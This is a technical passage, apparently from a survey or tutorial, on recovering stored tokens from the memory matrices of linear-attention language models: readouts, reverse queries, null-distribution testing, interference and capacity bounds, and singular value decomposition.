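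*Optimal noise rejection in linear associative memories* (Olivier, 1988) describes a memory that returns the stored vector for a clean key and minimises a squared-error cost when the key is corrupted. An auditor's candidate keys are usually slightly corrupted too, because the candidate text rarely matches the original exactly. The best λ depends on how large these errors are, and the auditor can set it using planted test items whose values are known.

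The probes $K(K^\top K+\lambda I)^{-1}$ equal $(KK^\top+\lambda I)^{-1}K$. The second form requires inverting a matrix with only as many rows as a key has coordinates, typically 128, so the matrix stays small even when the bank of keys is large.

### What happens when the bank is wrong

The joint readout divides the contents of the matrix among the candidates in the bank. If the bank is incomplete or contains keys the model never wrote to, the division is wrong, and even the values read at correct candidates can be wrong. The table shows this for the additive matrix in the example, whose true contents are (1, 0) at $k_1$ and (0, 1) at $k_2$. The readouts use no ridge term. Where the keys are linearly dependent, the pseudoinverse replaces the inverse and selects the values with the smallest norm that fit.

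| Keys in the bank | Value at k₁ | Value at k₂ | Value at the wrong key |
|---|---|---|---|
| k₁ and k₂ | (1, 0) | (0, 1) | – |
| k₁ only | (1, 0.6) | – | – |
| k₁, k₂ and (0, 1) | (0.82, 0.30) | (0.30, 0.50) | (−0.24, 0.40) |
| k₁ and (0.8, 0.6) | (1, −0.47) | – | (0, 1.33) |

When $k_2$ is missing from the bank, the joint readout at $k_1$ is no better than the direct one. No key in the bank accounts for the second item, so its leakage stays in the value read out for the first.

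Adding an unwritten key to a complete bank does more damage in this example. Three keys in two dimensions can't be independent, so the calculation spreads the contents over all three. The value at $k_1$ shrinks by almost a fifth and gains a false second coordinate. In a matrix with more columns, the extra key could have been independent of the others. The exact answer for it would then have been zero, and the other values would have stayed correct. A few spurious candidates are therefore harmless in a large matrix if the bank contains every key that was used and the copy has little error, but an auditor can rarely rely on the bank being complete.

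The last row is probably the most realistic case. The key (0.8, 0.6) has a cosine of 0.96 with $k_2$, as might happen if the auditor found the right sentence but had the wrong opening for the document. The readout for this key has exactly the right direction but is a third too large. The main damage is to the readout for $k_1$. Although $k_1$ is exact, the approximate key causes an overcorrection that changes the second coordinate from 0.6 in the direct readout to −0.47.

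Subtracting the rebuilt matrix $WK^\top$ from S can show that the bank is missing something, but not always. In the second row of the table, the remainder has 32% of the squared size of S, which clearly shows a gap. In the last two rows nothing is left, because any two independent keys can rebuild any matrix with two columns. On average, n random keys account for n/$d_k$ of the squared size, so 64 meaningless keys explain about half of a matrix with 128 columns. A good fit is therefore informative only when the bank has far fewer than $d_k$ keys or explains far more than random keys would.

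A text of several thousand tokens writes many more keys than the matrix has columns, so a full joint readout is impossible even with a perfect log. A workable compromise is to search with direct readouts, shortlist perhaps a dozen keys, and apply the joint readout with a ridge term to those. A candidate that looks convincing in only one of the two readouts is suspect.

### Turning a value into a token

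Either readout produces a vector of perhaps 128 numbers. To identify a token, the auditor has to compare this vector with something.

Nearest-neighbour search compares the vector read out with a candidate key to a bank of saved values and picks the value with the highest cosine similarity. Cosine works better than distance here because decay and write strength change a value's magnitude. Subtracting the mean value from both the readout and the saved values first also helps. SiLU outputs never fall below about −0.28 but have no upper limit, so values tend to share a common direction, and even unrelated ones may look similar.

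Nearest-neighbour search tolerates a fair amount of interference. The direct readout of the additive matrix at $k_1$, (1, 0.6), has a cosine of 0.86 with the first value and 0.51 with the second, so the search still picks the right one. The delta-rule matrix gives (0.64, 0.6) at the same key, with cosines of 0.73 and 0.68, which is nearly a tie. The search also depends on the bank holding the right token in a similar context. If it doesn't, the search still returns a top match, and only the comparison with a null distribution can show that the match is meaningless.

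Another way to interpret a head's readout is to convert it into token scores using the model's own weights. The output projection turns the readout into the layer's contribution to the running vector for the current token, and the unembedding, the model's final matrix, turns that contribution into a score for each token in the vocabulary. This needs no bank of values, but how well it works depends on how much computation lies between the memory and the unembedding. In *Learning Associative Inference Using Fast Weight Memory*, Schlag, Munkhdalai and Schmidhuber (2020) trained a model with very little computation in between. It normalises the retrieved value, projects it, adds it to the hidden vector of a conventional recurrent network and multiplies the sum directly by the vocabulary matrix. In a modern language model, dozens of layers may follow the memory, and each can change what the contribution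 means. Applying the unembedding directly skips those layers, which assumes that the memory's layer uses the same directions for tokens as the last layer. That assumption is more plausible near the top of the model than near the bottom.

Gated DeltaNet also normalises each head's output and multiplies it by a gate computed from the current token. An auditor who queries the matrix with a stored key has no current token, so they have to either take a gate from a suitable run or skip this multiplication.

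Even when the path from a retrieved value to the vocabulary is short, the resulting token may be a prediction of the next token rather than a record of the one stored. For example, a value written at "France" could well raise the score of "Paris". Some values may not correspond to any word. Schlag and colleagues let their model use a retrieved value as part of the key for its next read, so it can follow a chain from a to b and from b to c. The value for b only has to work as part of that key. Projecting it onto the vocabulary would still produce a ranking of words, with no indication that the ranking is meaningless.

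The third option is a trained probe, a small classifier that learns to predict tokens from readouts. The auditor runs the model on many known texts, reads the matrices at known keys and trains the classifier on the results. The classifier can learn distortions that the other methods ignore, such as typical interference in that head. The auditor has to assume that the snapshot resembles the training data in length, subject and the number format the server used for its states.

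A classifier can also succeed by recognising the key instead of detecting what the matrix stores. A readout depends on both, so the classifier may learn what readout the key for "Paris" typically produces and answer "Paris" even if the text never mentioned it. To test for this, the auditor uses the same keys to read matrices from texts without the token. If the classifier still answers "Paris", it has learned to identify the key.

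### The reverse query

So far the auditor has supplied an address and received a value. The matrix can also be read the other way round, by multiplying its transpose by a value:

$$S^\top v = \sum_j k_j\,(v_j^\top v)$$

The result is a sum of keys, each weighted by how well its value matches v. This is useful if the auditor knows what content to look for but not which key it might be stored under.

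In the example's additive matrix, the reverse query recovers both keys exactly because the two values are orthogonal. Presenting (1, 0) returns the first key, (1, 0), and presenting (0, 1) returns the second, (0.6, 0.8). If the values overlapped, each answer would contain some of the other key. If a value is stored at several addresses, the reverse query returns the sum of those addresses, a separate problem that Smolensky pointed out in his own system.

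On the delta-rule matrix, the second key still comes back intact, but presenting (1, 0) returns (0.64, −0.48), which has a cosine of only 0.8 with the true first key. The second write removed the part of the first item that lay along $k_2$, which changed the key that item responds to. Park and colleagues call the result a time-evolved key. They show that a delta-rule matrix is a sum of the original values, each multiplied by its write strength and by its key as transformed by all later updates. So even when the values are perfectly distinct, the reverse query recovers the key an item now responds to, which may be far from the key the model used to store it.

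Some models use the reverse query during their updates. Irie and Gershman list OjaNet, which reads the matrix with the new value and subtracts the resulting address from the new key before writing. Dual DeltaNet adds a similar correction to KDA. After the usual delta-rule write, it queries the matrix with selected features of the current value and moves the addresses where those features are stored toward the current key. At one billion parameters, it averaged 74.5% on tests of finding an item in long text, compared with 64.3% for KDA. The reverse readout therefore seems to contain information that a model can use. But Qian and colleagues state that it doesn't in general recover the keys that queries match against, because linear attention learns to map keys to values, not values to keys. Their update also changes older values that resemble the new one, so a forward readout from a Dual DeltaNet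 matrix may return something that was never written for the original token.

They credit DART with the idea of decoding keys this way, though DART uses it for a narrower purpose. Mamba-2 processes text in chunks, and DART keeps the matrix that each chunk contributes. For each new token, DART computes a vector on the value side, presents it to every stored matrix, and gets back one "token-conditioned key" per chunk. It then takes the inner product of each key with the token's query and applies a softmax to determine how much to read from each chunk. Each key therefore depends on the new token, and it has to identify a useful chunk but need not match any key that the model wrote there.

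It works well for that purpose. In a test where small models had to memorise pairs in 1,024 tokens of text, the narrowest DART model recalled 95.9%, and removing the whole chunk-reading branch from the trained model reduced this to 0.1%. The chunks contained only 16 tokens each, so every chunk matrix held far fewer items than a typical snapshot. The model had also learned its value-side vectors for this task, an advantage an auditor with an arbitrary value doesn't have.

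The reverse query is therefore best used to build a shortlist. The auditor queries the matrix with the value of interest, finds the keys in the bank closest to the result, and checks each one with a forward readout. If many known values overlap, a joint reverse query can separate them using their Gram matrix, but it can still miss candidates and return spurious ones.

### Comparing scores with a null distribution

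A high score means little until the auditor knows how irrelevant keys score on the same matrix. In Park and colleagues' algebra, a readout at any vector is a weighted sum of stored values, so even an irrelevant key's readout will often resemble one of them.

The two-item example shows that a high score can be misleading. The direct readout of the additive matrix at $k_2$ has a cosine of 0.86 with the correct value, but about 16% of all directions in the plane score at least as high. The joint readout is more misleading. If the bank contains $k_1$ and any other key, the readout at the other key is a multiple of (0, 1), because its probe must be orthogonal to $k_1$ and the plane has only one such line. Half of all random keys therefore give a cosine of 1. Two dimensions exaggerate the problem, but it also occurs in a larger matrix as the number of candidates approaches the number of columns.

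To estimate how often an irrelevant key would score as well as the candidate by chance, the auditor repeats the entire procedure with control keys. If the real search used a joint readout, each control key has to take the candidate's place in the bank, with a new Gram matrix and the same ridge term. If the search then picked the best match from 10,000 saved values, each control run has to do that too. The resulting scores form the null distribution. If b of the m control keys score at least as high as the candidate, the usual estimate of the p-value is (b + 1)/(m + 1).

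Random vectors are the easiest controls to produce, but they are usually too weak. A trained head's keys are concentrated in some directions, and SiLU gives them a common bias, so real keys overlap with the contents of the matrix even when their tokens are unrelated to the text. Random vectors are spread evenly over all directions and tend to overlap little with those contents, so a candidate can easily score higher than they do just because it is a real key.

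Keys from unrelated documents make a fairer comparison if they come from the same layer and head, and keys matched to the candidate are better still. For a person's name, the controls could be other names in the same sentences, which tests whether the matrix responds to this name in particular or to any name in that position. Control keys should come from many documents, because keys from one paragraph are much less informative than the same number from different texts.

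The auditor can also use the same keys to query snapshots from unrelated texts of similar length. This shows whether the key for "Paris", for example, returns something close to the value for "Paris" from almost every matrix in that head, which control keys may miss. If it does, a match in the snapshot under examination is no evidence about its text.

The p-values must also be corrected for the size of the bank. With 5,000 candidates, about five will have a p-value below 0.001 even if none of them is related to the text. The Bonferroni correction divides the acceptable error rate by the number of tests, so keeping the chance of any false match in the whole bank to 5% requires a p-value of 0.00001 or less for each key. Estimating a p-value that small takes at least 99,999 controls.

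Comparing only the best scores takes less computation. The auditor assembles a control bank of 5,000 unrelated keys, searches it exactly as before, keeps only the highest score, and repeats this for 199 control banks in total. A real candidate that beats all 199 maxima has a corrected p-value of 0.005. If the control banks contain similar groups of keys, this method also accounts for similarities among the keys, which make the Bonferroni correction stricter than necessary.

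The correction has to cover everything the auditor searched. Trying 5,000 keys on all 2,304 matrices of Qwen3.8-27B produces about 11.5 million readouts, and the best of them will look impressive whatever text the model read. If the auditor chose a promising head after seeing the scores, each control search must select its head the same way. Selecting the head and the method beforehand on other snapshots makes most of this correction unnecessary.

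A candidate can pass the test without being the exact key the model used. The near-miss key (0.8, 0.6) returns (0.8, 0.96) in a direct readout, which is still closer to the second value than to the first. In a large bank, the keys that pass will often come in groups, such as one name in several similar sentences. The auditor should then report the whole group, since the top key may score highest because of interference.

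## Estimating interference between stored items

Comparing a readout with those from control keys shows whether it stands out, but not how much interference to expect. Without an estimate of interference, a failed search is hard to interpret. If a head holds only a dozen items, the right key should return something close to the stored value, so a poor readout suggests that the model never wrote the item. If the head holds a thousand, even the right key may return mostly other items' values.

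### The expected error for random keys

With keys of length one and no decay, the direct readout of an additive matrix at a stored key $k_i$ differs from the stored value by the interference

$$e_i = \sum_{j\neq i} g_{ij}\,v_j$$

where $g_{ij}$ is the Gram matrix entry for keys i and j. The squared length of this error is

$$\|e_i\|^2 = \sum_{j\neq i}\sum_{l\neq i} g_{ij}\,g_{il}\,v_j^\top v_l$$

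Suppose that the keys and values are independent random vectors of length one, with every direction equally likely. Two different values then have an average inner product of zero, so only the terms with j = l contribute on average. These are the squared key overlaps. The squared coordinates of a unit vector add up to one, and each of the $d_k$ coordinates has the same average share, so the squared overlap of two random keys averages $1/d_k$. With n − 1 other items in the matrix,

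$$\mathbb{E}\,\|e_i\|^2 = \frac{n-1}{d_k}$$

In *Understanding Transformer from the Perspective of Associative Memory*, Zhong, Xu and colleagues (2025) get nearly the same result for Gaussian vectors, whose lengths vary. They find that the squared noise is about $n/d_k$ times the squared signal.

For a head with 128 key coordinates, the formula gives the following errors. Random interference is nearly orthogonal to the stored value, so the cosine between the retrieved and stored values is approximately $1/\sqrt{1+\|e_i\|^2}$.

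| Items in the matrix | Expected squared error | Cosine with the right value |
|---|---|---|
| 13 | 0.09 | 0.96 |
| 64 | 0.49 | 0.82 |
| 128 | 0.99 | 0.71 |
| 840 | 6.55 | 0.36 |

At 13 items the error is about 0.3 times as long as the value, and at 128 items it is as long as the value. Random keys are never quite orthogonal, so interference starts with the second item and grows steadily, with no abrupt change at 128, the largest number of orthogonal keys the head can hold.

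Choosing the keys carefully reduces interference only slightly when the number of items $n$ is much larger than the key dimension $d_k$. The squared entries of the Gram matrix sum to at least $n^2/d_k$ for any choice of keys, because its eigenvalues sum to $n$ and at most $d_k$ of them are nonzero. With uncorrelated values, the average squared error is therefore at least $n/d_k - 1$. At 128 items, orthogonal keys reduce the error from 0.99 to zero, but at 1,024 items the best possible keys reduce it from 7.99 to 7.

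The worst overlaps depend much more on how the keys are designed. Ghriss and Chakraborty (2026), in *Kernelized Linear Attention*, calculate how many dimensions are needed to keep every overlap among 100,000 keys at or below 0.05. Random keys need about 18,421 and a known mathematical construction needs 802, while the theoretical minimum is 399. With random keys, a few items can therefore be far harder to read than you would expect from the average overlap.

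### Accurate vectors and correct choices

The tolerable amount of interference depends on how the auditor will use the readout. If the auditor needs the actual numbers, perhaps to pass them through the output projection, the error must be small, so n must be well below $d_k$. For example, a 128-column head can store at most 13 items if the squared error must stay under a tenth.

Identifying the value in a bank is much easier, because the right value only has to score higher than the others. Suppose the bank holds M values and the auditor scores each by its inner product with the readout. The right one scores about 1. An unrelated value w scores

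$$w^\top S k_i = \sum_j g_{ij}\,(w^\top v_j)$$

which varies around zero. Each $w^\top v_j$ has variance $1/d_v$, so when n is much larger than $d_k$, the variance of the whole score is about $n/(d_kd_v)$. The largest of M independent normal variables is roughly $\sqrt{2\ln M}$ standard deviations above the mean. The right value therefore stays ahead up to about

$$n \approx \frac{d_k\,d_v}{2\ln M}$$

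For a 128-by-128 head and a bank of 16,384 values, this gives about 840 items. With that many items, the readout's cosine with the right value is only 0.36, while the highest cosine among 16,384 unrelated values is typically about 0.34. The right value ranks first only a little more than half the time. Under the same random model, the head can store about 300 items if the right value must rank first 99% of the time.

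This model assumes additive writes without decay, exact candidate keys, and independent random keys and values. It also assumes that the bank contains the right value and no near-duplicates. A bank with the same name in fifty similar sentences breaks the last assumption, although confusing two of those sentences may not matter to the auditor. *Sparse Delta Memory* (2026) compared architectures on the same kinds of keys and found that recall depends on state size in trained models too.

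### What the best possible matrix could hold

An additive matrix is only one way to store the pairs. Barnfield, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Sharp Capacity Thresholds in Linear Associative Memory*, asked how many pairs any d-by-d matrix could hold, even one constructed with full knowledge of all the keys and values. They required every key to give its own value the highest score among all n stored values. For independent Gaussian keys and values, they proved that the ratio

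$$\frac{d^2}{n\ln n}$$

has a critical value of 2 as n and d grow. If the ratio stays above 2, a suitable matrix exists with probability approaching one. If it stays below 2, with probability approaching one there is no such matrix.

The rough estimate above gives the same constant when the bank consists of the n stored values, but it applies only to a typical item in an additive matrix. Barnfield and colleagues show that the plain sum of outer products needs a higher ratio, 8, to get every item right. With d = 128, a ratio of 8 corresponds to about 350 items and a ratio of 2 to about 1,160.

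To close this gap, their proof reserves some coordinates and uses them to add corrections for the few items that the additive matrix gets wrong. The reserved share shrinks toward zero as n grows, but very slowly. For 1,160 items and d = 128, the formula in the proof would reserve 100 of the 128 coordinates, so the construction isn't practical for a head of this size. The threshold is also imprecise at this size. From simulations and a simpler model, Barnfield and colleagues conjecture a correction that would raise the limit at d = 128 from 1,160 to roughly 1,830.

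A language model writes to the matrix one token at a time, before it has seen the later ones, and has no separate step for repairing failed items, so it doesn't choose the best possible matrix. The threshold is therefore only an upper limit on the number of pairs a head can store. No write rule lets a head rank the correct value first for every one of several thousand distinct random pairs, but the theorem doesn't guarantee that a head will do so for 500 pairs.

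The correct value for a stored item can rank near the top even when it doesn't score highest. Barnfield and colleagues estimate that in an additive matrix with $n = \alpha d^2$ items, the correct value of a typical item scores higher than a fraction $\Phi(1/\sqrt{\alpha})$ of the other values, where Φ is the normal distribution function. With 4,096 items and d = 128, α is 0.25 and the fraction is 97.7%, so about 93 other values score higher than the correct one. An auditor couldn't identify the value from this readout, but could use it to shorten a list of candidates.

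### Keys that are not random

Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *A Geometry-Based Capacity Theory for Finite-Feature Associative Memory*, replace the average overlap of random keys with the overlaps of the actual ones. For values that are roughly orthogonal, an item's readout has a cosine of about

$$\Big(1+\sum_{j\neq i} g_{ij}^2\Big)^{-1/2}$$

with the right value. For the two items in the running example this gives $1/\sqrt{1.36}$, or 0.86, exactly the cosine of their direct readouts.

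In a memory that first passes each key through a random feature map with R outputs, the interference has two parts. One part, about $(n-1)/R$, is noise from the map and shrinks as R grows. The other is the sum of squared similarities between the original inputs, which adding features cannot remove. In a head without such a map, the Gram matrix of the keys includes all the interference, so the auditor doesn't have to separate the two parts.

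Most of the keys were image embeddings, the vectors that a vision network produces for pictures. For 4,096 photographs processed by ResNet50, the part of the interference that adding features cannot remove averaged 1.66, which limited the cosine to 0.65 on average. These embeddings had 2,048 dimensions, but most of their variation lay along a few directions. Subtracting the mean embedding reduced the interference to 0.05 and raised the limit to 0.98. Whitening, which also evens out the variation across directions, raised the limit above 0.99 with only 256 dimensions. The number of key dimensions can therefore be a poor guide to how much a memory holds.

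The formula predicted the measured cosines with an average error of 0.004 across 72 combinations of image network, preprocessing and memory size. A version that ignored the similarity between keys had an average error of 0.29.

Closely related items also interfered more. Zhang and colleagues stored 120 medical scan slices, either one from each of 120 patients or five neighbouring slices from each of 24. Using neighbouring slices lowered the limit on the cosine by 0.02 to 0.10. A text that mentions one person many times in similar sentences could have the same effect.

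The simple formula fails when the values are correlated, because the leaked values no longer point in unrelated directions. With values from a second vision network, its average error was 0.113. The double sum above, which also uses the inner products of the values, reduced the error to 0.004. Zhang and colleagues always read with exact keys, and none of their memories came from a trained language model, so these results are better evidence for the algebra than for the size of the errors in a real head.

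We can roughly estimate how far SiLU's bias might move a real head from the random case by assuming that SiLU's inputs are independent standard normal numbers. The overlap of two unrelated keys would then average 0.12, and its square would average 0.022 instead of 0.0078. With 64 items and uncorrelated values, the expected squared error would rise from 0.49 to about 1.4. If the values had the same bias, the leaked values would partly add up instead of cancelling, and the error would reach about 8 with values scaled to length one. Most of the extra error lies in the direction of the mean value, so the auditor can remove it by deleting that direction from both the readout and the bank.

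### Old and new items under the delta rule

In an additive matrix without decay, two items of equal length disturb each other equally, whichever came first. The delta rule breaks this symmetry. Let $u_t = \beta_t(v_t - \alpha_t S_{t-1}k_t)$ be the pseudo-value that the head adds at token t. For keys of length one, the error at the new key immediately after the write is

$$S_tk_t - v_t = (1-\beta_t)\,(\alpha_t S_{t-1}k_t - v_t)$$

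so a full-strength write leaves no error there. At an older key $k_i$, the same write gives

$$S_tk_i = \alpha_t S_{t-1}k_i + g_{it}\,u_t$$

The old readout decays and then changes by a multiple of the new pseudo-value. Applying this equation to every write after item i gives its readout in the final matrix:

$$S_Tk_i = A_i\,S_ik_i + \sum_{t>i} A_t\,g_{it}\,u_t$$

where $A_t$ is the product of all the decay gates after token t. The sum contains only later writes. Earlier items affect the readout only through $S_ik_i$, from which item i's own write has already removed a share $\beta_i$ of their interference. In KDA, the overlap between $k_t$ and $k_i$ has to weight each channel by its decay since token t.

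For two items with overlap g, starting from an empty matrix, the readouts are

$$S_2k_2 = \beta_2v_2 + \alpha_2\beta_1(1-\beta_2)\,g\,v_1$$

$$S_2k_1 = \alpha_2\beta_1(1-\beta_2g^2)\,v_1 + \beta_2\,g\,v_2$$

With g = 0.6, full-strength writes and no decay, these formulas reproduce the readouts from the running example, (0, 1) for the newer item and (0.64, 0.6) for the older one. With both write strengths at 0.5, the readouts are (0.15, 0.5) for the newer item and (0.41, 0.3) for the older one. Their cosines with the correct values are 0.96 and 0.81, compared with 1 and 0.73 at full strength, so weaker writes narrow the gap between the two items. As the write strengths approach zero, both cosines approach the additive value of 0.86. A decay gate of 0.9 with full-strength writes widens the gap. The newer item's readout is still exact, but the older item's becomes (0.576, 0.6), which contains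 more of the newer item's value than its own.

When a text replaces one value with another, the newer item's advantage also depends on how closely the two keys match. *Error Correction in Trained TTT Layers* (2026) reports a simulation with 128-dimensional keys in which an old value and then a new one were written at noisy copies of the same key. The advantage was measured as a margin, the readout's cosine with the new value minus its cosine with the old one. Full-strength delta-rule writes gave a margin of 0.999 without noise, 0.738 when the noisy keys had a cosine of about 0.87 with the original, and 0.384 at a cosine of about 0.66. Additive writes gave margins within 0.001 of zero throughout.

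Weak writes replace an old value slowly even when the keys match exactly. If a head writes the old value r times and then the new one r times, all at strength β, the readout contains $q(1-q)$ of the old value and $1-q$ of the new, where $q=(1-\beta)^r$. One write of each at β = 0.1 leaves 0.09 of the old value and 0.10 of the new. An auditor who finds both values should therefore not conclude that the text presented them as alternatives.

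In a long text, the delta rule makes the age of an item much more important than the total number of items. Suppose the head writes at random unit keys with full strength and no decay. Each write removes an average of $1/d_k$ of what remains of an old item, so after m later writes the readout contains about

$$q_m = (1-1/d_k)^m$$

of the original value. With 128 columns, half is gone after 88 writes. At a constant write strength β, the loss per write is $\beta/d_k$, and decay multiplies what remains by α each time. With full-strength writes and a gate of 0.99, half is gone after about 39.

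Under the same assumptions, each full-strength write removes on average $1/d_k$ of the matrix's squared size and adds 1, so the squared size levels off at $d_k$ and the average squared readout at 1. At that point, for an item stored $m$ writes ago, the inner product between the readout and the stored value averages $q_m$, so the expected squared error is $2(1-q_m)$. The error is 0.19 after 13 writes, 0.79 after 64 and 1.27 after 128, and it approaches 2, the squared distance between two unrelated unit vectors.

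After a thousand additive writes, the vector read out for each item would have a cosine of about 0.34 with its stored value, which is just enough to pick that value from a bank of 16,384. Under the delta rule, the latest 140 or so items would have a higher cosine than this, and the other 860 would have a lower one. With full-strength writes at random keys, the delta rule therefore favours recent items at the expense of older ones.

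A trained model can preserve old items by writing weakly at unimportant tokens, but it has limited information for deciding when to do so. *Kalman Delta Networks* (2026) points out that DeltaNet, Gated DeltaNet and KDA all predict the write strength from the current token, not from how reliable the stored association is. A well-established item therefore gets no extra protection when a similar key arrives.

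Changes to old items may be correlated. *When Forgetting is not Catastrophic* (2026) analyses the same kind of update during fine-tuning, where each new fact adds its error to the old ones in proportion to the overlap of their keys. If all keys share a common component, these overlaps are nearly equal, so the old items shift by nearly the same amount. An auditor who knows the original values of several old items could estimate this shared shift and subtract it before reading the others.

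Some interference remains under any write rule. *Integral DeltaNet* (2026) gives an example with three two-dimensional keys where $k_1=k_2+k_3$. Because reading is linear, every matrix must satisfy $Sk_1=Sk_2+Sk_3$, so the three values can all read back exactly only if the first is the sum of the other two. A head with 128 columns has at least one such constraint once it receives a 129th key.

### When the auditor knows the keys

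If the log contains an item's key and value, the auditor can measure the interference directly. McDermott, Heath and Parhi (2025), in *LoLA*, call $\|Sk_i-v_i\|$ the self-recall error (in their models, the readout is also divided by the running total). They used it to decide which pairs to keep in a small cache outside the matrix. On a test of finding a pass-key in 4,000 tokens of text, the cache raised a model's accuracy from 0.6% to 97.4% without further training. The cached pairs need new scores after each update because later writes change what the matrix returns.

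The auditor can't calculate this error for an item whose value is missing from the log. The Gram matrix gives an estimate from the keys instead, and shows which items cause the interference. For an additive matrix with decay, the estimate is

$$I_i = \sum_{j\neq i}\left(\frac{A_j\,\|v_j\|}{A_i\,\|v_i\|}\right)^2 g_{ij}^2$$

with a predicted cosine of $1/\sqrt{1+I_i}$. If the lengths of the values are unknown, the auditor can treat them as equal. The ratio $A_j/A_i$ makes old items harder to read even under additive writes. With a gate of 0.99, a new write adds about 7.5 times as much to $I_i$ for an item 100 tokens old as it would for an item written just now with the same overlap. In a long text with random 128-dimensional keys, the total is about 0.39 for the newest item and 2.9 for one that is 100 tokens old.

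The auditor should check these predictions on items whose values are in the log. If the measured cosines are consistently lower than predicted, the values are probably correlated, and the estimate needs the full double sum with the value inner products. Large differences in both directions more likely mean that some logged keys or gates are wrong.

For a delta-rule matrix, the auditor first replays the log to compute the pseudo-values, then adds up the later writes as in the formula for $S_Tk_i$. *A Hippocampus for Linear Attention* (2026) shows that for unit keys, the size of a write equals the write strength times the length of the difference between the new value and the stored one, which is the length of $u_t$. A write shifts the readout at an old key by this length times the absolute overlap of the two keys, so the shift is never larger than the length itself. Sorting later writes by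 that product puts the most damaging ones first.

Logging every key may take too much space, but a fixed-size record can replace the log for additive matrices. *DeltaNet-PC* (2026) measures the disturbance from a write as the sum of $\|\Delta S\,k_i\|^2$ over all past keys, where ΔS is the change in the matrix. This seems to require storing every key, but the sum depends on the keys only through

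$$C = \sum_j k_jk_j^\top$$

For a 128-column head, C takes 64 KiB in FP32, regardless of text length. For any stored key, $k_i^\top C k_i - 1$ is the sum of its squared overlaps with the other stored keys. With decay, the record becomes $C_t=\alpha_t^2C_{t-1}+k_tk_t^\top$, and the auditor subtracts $A_i^2$ instead of 1, then divides by $A_i^2$. This works for any candidate key, but it can't account for correlated values or identify which items cause the interference.

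### When only the matrix is available

Without the keys, the possible range of interference is very wide. The lower bound is always zero, because writes at orthogonal keys could have produced any matrix. This includes the additive matrix in the running example, where each item's actual squared error is 0.36.

The auditor can get an upper bound on the error from the largest singular value of S, which is the greatest length that any unit key can read out. If the stored value has length one, the error's length is at most that singular value plus one. In the example, the largest singular value is about 1.26, so the squared error is at most 5.1, fourteen times the true figure. For 64 random items in a 128-by-128 matrix, the bound on the squared error is about 9.6, about twenty times the expected value of 0.49.

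Reading with random unit vectors estimates typical interference instead of bounding it. The average squared length of these readouts is exactly the sum of the squared entries of $S$ divided by $d_k$, so the auditor needs to run probes only to see how much the readouts vary. For an additive matrix with random keys and values, the average is $n/d_k$, almost the same as the true interference.

This agreement disappears when keys and values share a bias. In the SiLU calculation with 64 items, random probes would give an average squared readout of about 0.95, while the true squared error is about 8. Keys from unrelated texts are better probes than random vectors, as in the search with control keys. For an additive matrix, reading with them gives almost the same amount of interference as reading with a stored key.

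An auditor can also estimate interference from the number of tokens, $n$. For additive writes with unit keys, uncorrelated unit values and no decay, the average squared error is at least $n/d_k-1$, which is 31 for a 4,096-token text and a 128-column head. The length of such a text is therefore enough to conclude that a typical direct readout is mostly interference.

Even good control keys can't give the error for a particular item in a delta-rule matrix, because that error depends on the item's age. In a full matrix with random keys and full-strength writes, control readouts have an average squared length of 1. The actual squared error is zero for the newest item, about 1 for an item 88 writes old, and close to 2 for an item that is effectively lost. If the auditor knows roughly where in the text the item appeared, $2(1-q_m)$ is a better estimate, though its accuracy depends on how well the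 random-key assumption holds.

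## What singular values and singular vectors show

The largest singular value, which gave an upper bound on interference, is part of a decomposition that requires only the matrix itself. The singular value decomposition (SVD) writes S as a sum of outer products:

$$S=\sum_i \sigma_i\,\ell_i\,r_i^\top$$

The right singular vectors $r_i$ have one coordinate for each column of S, as keys do, and the left singular vectors $\ell_i$ have one for each row, as values do. Each set is orthonormal. The singular values $\sigma_i$ are nonnegative and ordered from largest to smallest. Multiplying S by $r_i$ gives $\sigma_i\ell_i$, so $r_1$ is the unit-length probe with the longest readout, and $r_2$ has the longest readout among unit-length probes orthogonal to $r_1$.

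The SVD returns only one of the many sets of key-value pairs that could have produced the matrix, and it is usually not the set that was stored. An auditor could easily mistake it for a list of the stored pairs, each with a key, a value and a strength.

### Why singular vectors are rarely the stored items

Take an additive matrix $S=VK^\top$ that holds n items, and any invertible n-by-n matrix A. Then

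$$S=VK^\top=(VA)\,(KA^{-\top})^\top$$

where $A^{-\top}$ is the transpose of the inverse of A. The columns of VA are a different set of values, each a mixture of the originals, and the columns of $KA^{-\top}$ are a matching set of keys. Writing the new values at the new keys builds exactly the same matrix. If the keys are linearly independent and so are the values, S determines the space that the keys span and the space that the values span, but not which vectors in those spaces the model wrote. The SVD returns a set in which both sides are orthogonal, and nothing forces a model's own keys and values to be.

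In the two-item example, the additive matrix has singular values 1.265 and 0.632. Its first right singular vector, (0.894, 0.447), lies halfway between the two keys. The second, (−0.447, 0.894), points along their difference. The left singular vectors, (0.707, 0.707) and (−0.707, 0.707), point along the sum and difference of the two values. The two items contribute equally to each component.

Knowing that every key and value has length one narrows the possibilities but does not determine which pairs were stored. The same matrix results from writing the value (0.316, 0.949) at the key (0.316, 0.949) and the value (0.949, 0.316) at the key (0.949, −0.316). These keys are orthogonal and their values overlap, whereas the model wrote orthogonal values at overlapping keys. The number of free parameters grows quickly with the number of items. For 12 items, A has 144 entries and the unit lengths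 impose only 24 conditions, which leaves about 120 numbers free.

The delta-rule matrix from the example is a partial exception. Its singular values are 1 and 0.8, its left singular vectors are exactly the two stored values, and its first right singular vector is the second key, (0.6, 0.8). Its second right singular vector is not the first key but (0.8, −0.6), the direction of the part of $k_1$ that remained after the second write.

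This happens only because the values are orthogonal and the write has full strength. If the second value is (0.6, 0.8) instead of (0, 1), the matrix becomes

$$\begin{pmatrix}1&0\\0.48&0.64\end{pmatrix}$$

with singular values 1.154 and 0.554. The first left vector is now (0.82, 0.57) and the first right vector (0.949, 0.316), and neither is a stored value or key. If the values stay orthogonal but the second write has a strength of 0.5, the left vectors turn 16 degrees away from the values.

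The spaces spanned by the singular vectors are still useful for short texts. Nazari and Rusch prove by induction that, under the delta rule with a single decay gate, the rows of S are always linear combinations of the keys written so far, and its columns are linear combinations of the values. Suppose a head has processed only 12 tokens, with independent keys and independent values. Every key it wrote then lies in the 12-dimensional space spanned by the right singular vectors, whereas a random 128-dimensional vector has on average 12/128, or about 9%, of its squared length there. An auditor can therefore reject most wrong candidate keys without knowing any values. After 128 independent keys, the space includes every possible candidate, so the test can't reject any.

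### When singular vectors do identify items

If the keys are orthogonal, the values are orthogonal and no two items are equally strong, each pair of singular vectors gives the directions of one stored item's key and value, though both signs may be flipped. An item's strength is the length of its value times the length of its key times the fraction left after decay. When two items are equally strong, the SVD can return any rotation of the two.

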